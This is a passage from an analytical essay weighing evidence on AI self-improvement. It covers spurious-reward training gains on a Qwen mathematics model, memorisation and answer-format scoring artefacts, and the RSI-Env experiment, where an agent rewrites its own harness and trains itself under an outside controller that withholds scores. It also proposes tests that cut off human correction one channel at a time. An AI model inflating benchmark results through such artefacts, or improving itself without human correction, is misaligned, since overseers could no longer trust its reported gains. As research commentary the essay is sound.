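*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known warning about such results. The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Similar training often did not improve models from the Llama and OLMo families. Anyone who had tested a new form of internal feedback only on the Qwen model could therefore have credited the feedback with a gain that random rewards would largely have produced too.

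Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to at most 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so the rule does not limit its increase. Random updates therefore tend to favour whatever the model was already likely to write. Under such uninformative rewards, the share of answers in which the Qwen model worked through problems by writing code it could not run rose from 65% to over 90%.

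Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a simpler explanation, that the model had already seen the test. When they gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test released later, the Qwen model's rate was zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards produced no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise suggests that random rewards lead a model to retrieve stored answers.

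Memorised answers can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, though. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains in other model families, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds them for a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. Mao and colleagues found them on newly generated arithmetic problems, using versions of an OLMo model from different stages of its original training. The effect was erratic, however, and among the twelve versions from the later part of that training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 (over eight runs).

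Chen and colleagues argue that clipping gives the model no useful signal, and that random rewards do less harm to an accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. Mao and colleagues object that this explanation leaves out a property of the model. They gave two versions of the OLMo model the same answers and the same random rewards, and the later version gained more. With one set of answers, it gained 13.7 points, while the earlier version gained 2.9.

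Another experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests where the gains come from. They replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the required answer format. The model's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. Since random tokens can't teach arithmetic, the model must already have had most of the ability shown in the best run. This looks like sharpening, although they leave the exact mechanism open.

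Scores can also rise because of how a program reads the answers. Models that train on mathematics often learn to put the final answer in a marked box, and many scoring programs look there first. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, rescored four pairs of 7-billion-weight models on general-knowledge and science questions. Under the usual programs, the models trained on mathematics gained 22.5 points of accuracy on average. Under a program that read boxed and unboxed answers alike, the gain was 4.0 points. Independent readings of the responses by other language models also indicated that most of the gain came from format. In one larger pair, almost none of it did, so the size of the error can't be assumed in advance.

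Untrained models can also score too low for other reasons. Wu and colleagues found that a chat-style prompt sharply reduced the Qwen model's accuracy, so part of its apparent gain came from getting used to the prompt. In an essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies that can make training look more effective than it was. A fair test would therefore give the untrained model a prompt that suits it and read both models' answers the same way.

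These problems affect some of the evidence for closed learning. Shafayat and colleagues also used a Qwen mathematics model in their majority-vote experiments, so the early gains need the same checks. Using newly generated logic puzzles avoids memorised answers but not necessarily the other errors.

### RSI-Env

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most studies to testing an agent that directs its own improvement. The agent consisted of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and a simple harness, the program that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. It had up to ten three-hour rounds to rewrite the harness, train the model or do both. Each new version then took over the work. A controller outside the agent's reach checked that new versions ran properly but did not give the agent their benchmark scores.

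In one run the agent could choose what to improve, and in three others it received a broad goal with no named benchmark. The tests were GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions), AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 practical computing tasks) and SimpleQA (500 short factual questions).

| Goal | Updates in the final version | GPQA | AIME | Terminal-Bench | SimpleQA |
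|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | None | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Agent's own choice | Harness once | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | Harness once, model once | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Use of tools | Harness seven times | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | Harness once, model once | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

The main result without a set goal is the rise on GPQA from 65.2% to 73.2%. The weights did not change, so the whole gain came from how the new harness used the model. The harness may have drawn out abilities the model already had, or it may have spent more computation on each question. Qu and colleagues don't compare it with the original agent given equal computation, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The gain is about 16 questions. Treating the two scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of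 up to 4.6 points, so chance may account for part of the gain. The gain on AIME is one problem out of 30.

The system was also open, because the agent had network access and outside software libraries and could run commands on a computer. Its instructions prohibited looking for benchmark material, but not using other outside information.

This matters most for SimpleQA, where the answers are contingent facts. The score rose from 82.0% to 85.0% after the agent changed its harness, and to 88.0% after it wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them. A closed agent could raise its score on such questions mainly by recalling facts from its weights more reliably. The agent's goal for this run was to "retrieve and organize information", which could mean recalling it or looking it up. Qu and colleagues do not say whether the agent could search the web during the test, and they give no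 score for the model without tools.

The 48 examples are too few to contain answers to most of the questions, but the agent could have learned a habit from them, such as checking an answer before giving it. Rerunning every version without a network connection would show how much of the gain depends on outside information.

Qu and colleagues describe the two steps as sustained recursive improvement. Each step added three points, or 15 questions, and the standard error of such a difference could be as high as about 2.4 points. Two such steps can't show whether progress would continue. In a separate run, the agent could request its SimpleQA score while it worked, and it finished at 65.6%, well below its starting score. With only one run for each goal, it is hard to know how much of any change came from chance.

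The other tests serve as a second hidden measure. The agent that worked on knowledge lost 12.2 points on GPQA, and the one that chose its own goal lost 4.8 points on SimpleQA. Both had instructions to avoid such losses, but their own checks did not prevent them. Their internal feedback therefore did not protect everything their goal included. Schaul worries about this gap between goal and feedback, although a few updates can't show whether it would widen over time.

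### Laboratories' figures

Companies' figures about AI in their own research, such as the survey of Anthropic's engineers that Cunningham and colleagues used, are harder to interpret. Suppose a company reported that its model now did a quarter of its research, up from almost none six months earlier. If the company had used its own models for this estimate, people would need to check a sample of the ratings, in case the models overrated their own contribution.

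Even an accurate figure would measure a share of the work, not a share of the information that the work depends on. Suppose an AI system carries out 99 of every 100 steps in a project, and in the remaining step a person rejects any reward function that has started to favour bad answers. Without that person, the system might spend months getting better at the wrong thing.

One can put the general problem in terms of probability. Let A be the hypothesis that the system would keep improving if someone sealed it, and B the hypothesis that it would soon stall. After an observation E, the odds of A against B are

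(odds before E) × P(E|A) / P(E|B)

Suppose E is a steady rise in the AI's share of research at a laboratory where people, new data and outside tests still correct mistakes. E is about as likely under B as under A, because B predicts a stall only once those corrections stop. If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

An open system's failure to improve would be more informative about closed systems than its success, because an open system can do anything a closed one can by ignoring outside input. If AI systems stopped improving even with human help and fresh data, that would count against closed self-improvement too, unless the outside material caused the problem. Success in an open laboratory still gives some indirect support, because it shows that models can do parts of the work a closed system would have to do for itself. It doesn't show whether they could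 do this without outside correction.

A laboratory could get more direct evidence by closing one channel at a time in matched copies of its research system. One copy would keep everything the system normally has, one would get no new outside data, one no human decisions and one no results from outside tests. The observer would test all of them but return results only to the copies allowed to have them. If the copy without human decisions fell behind after a few months, the laboratory would know that its headline figure had left out the human contribution. A last copy, with every channel closed, would test Schaul's claim.
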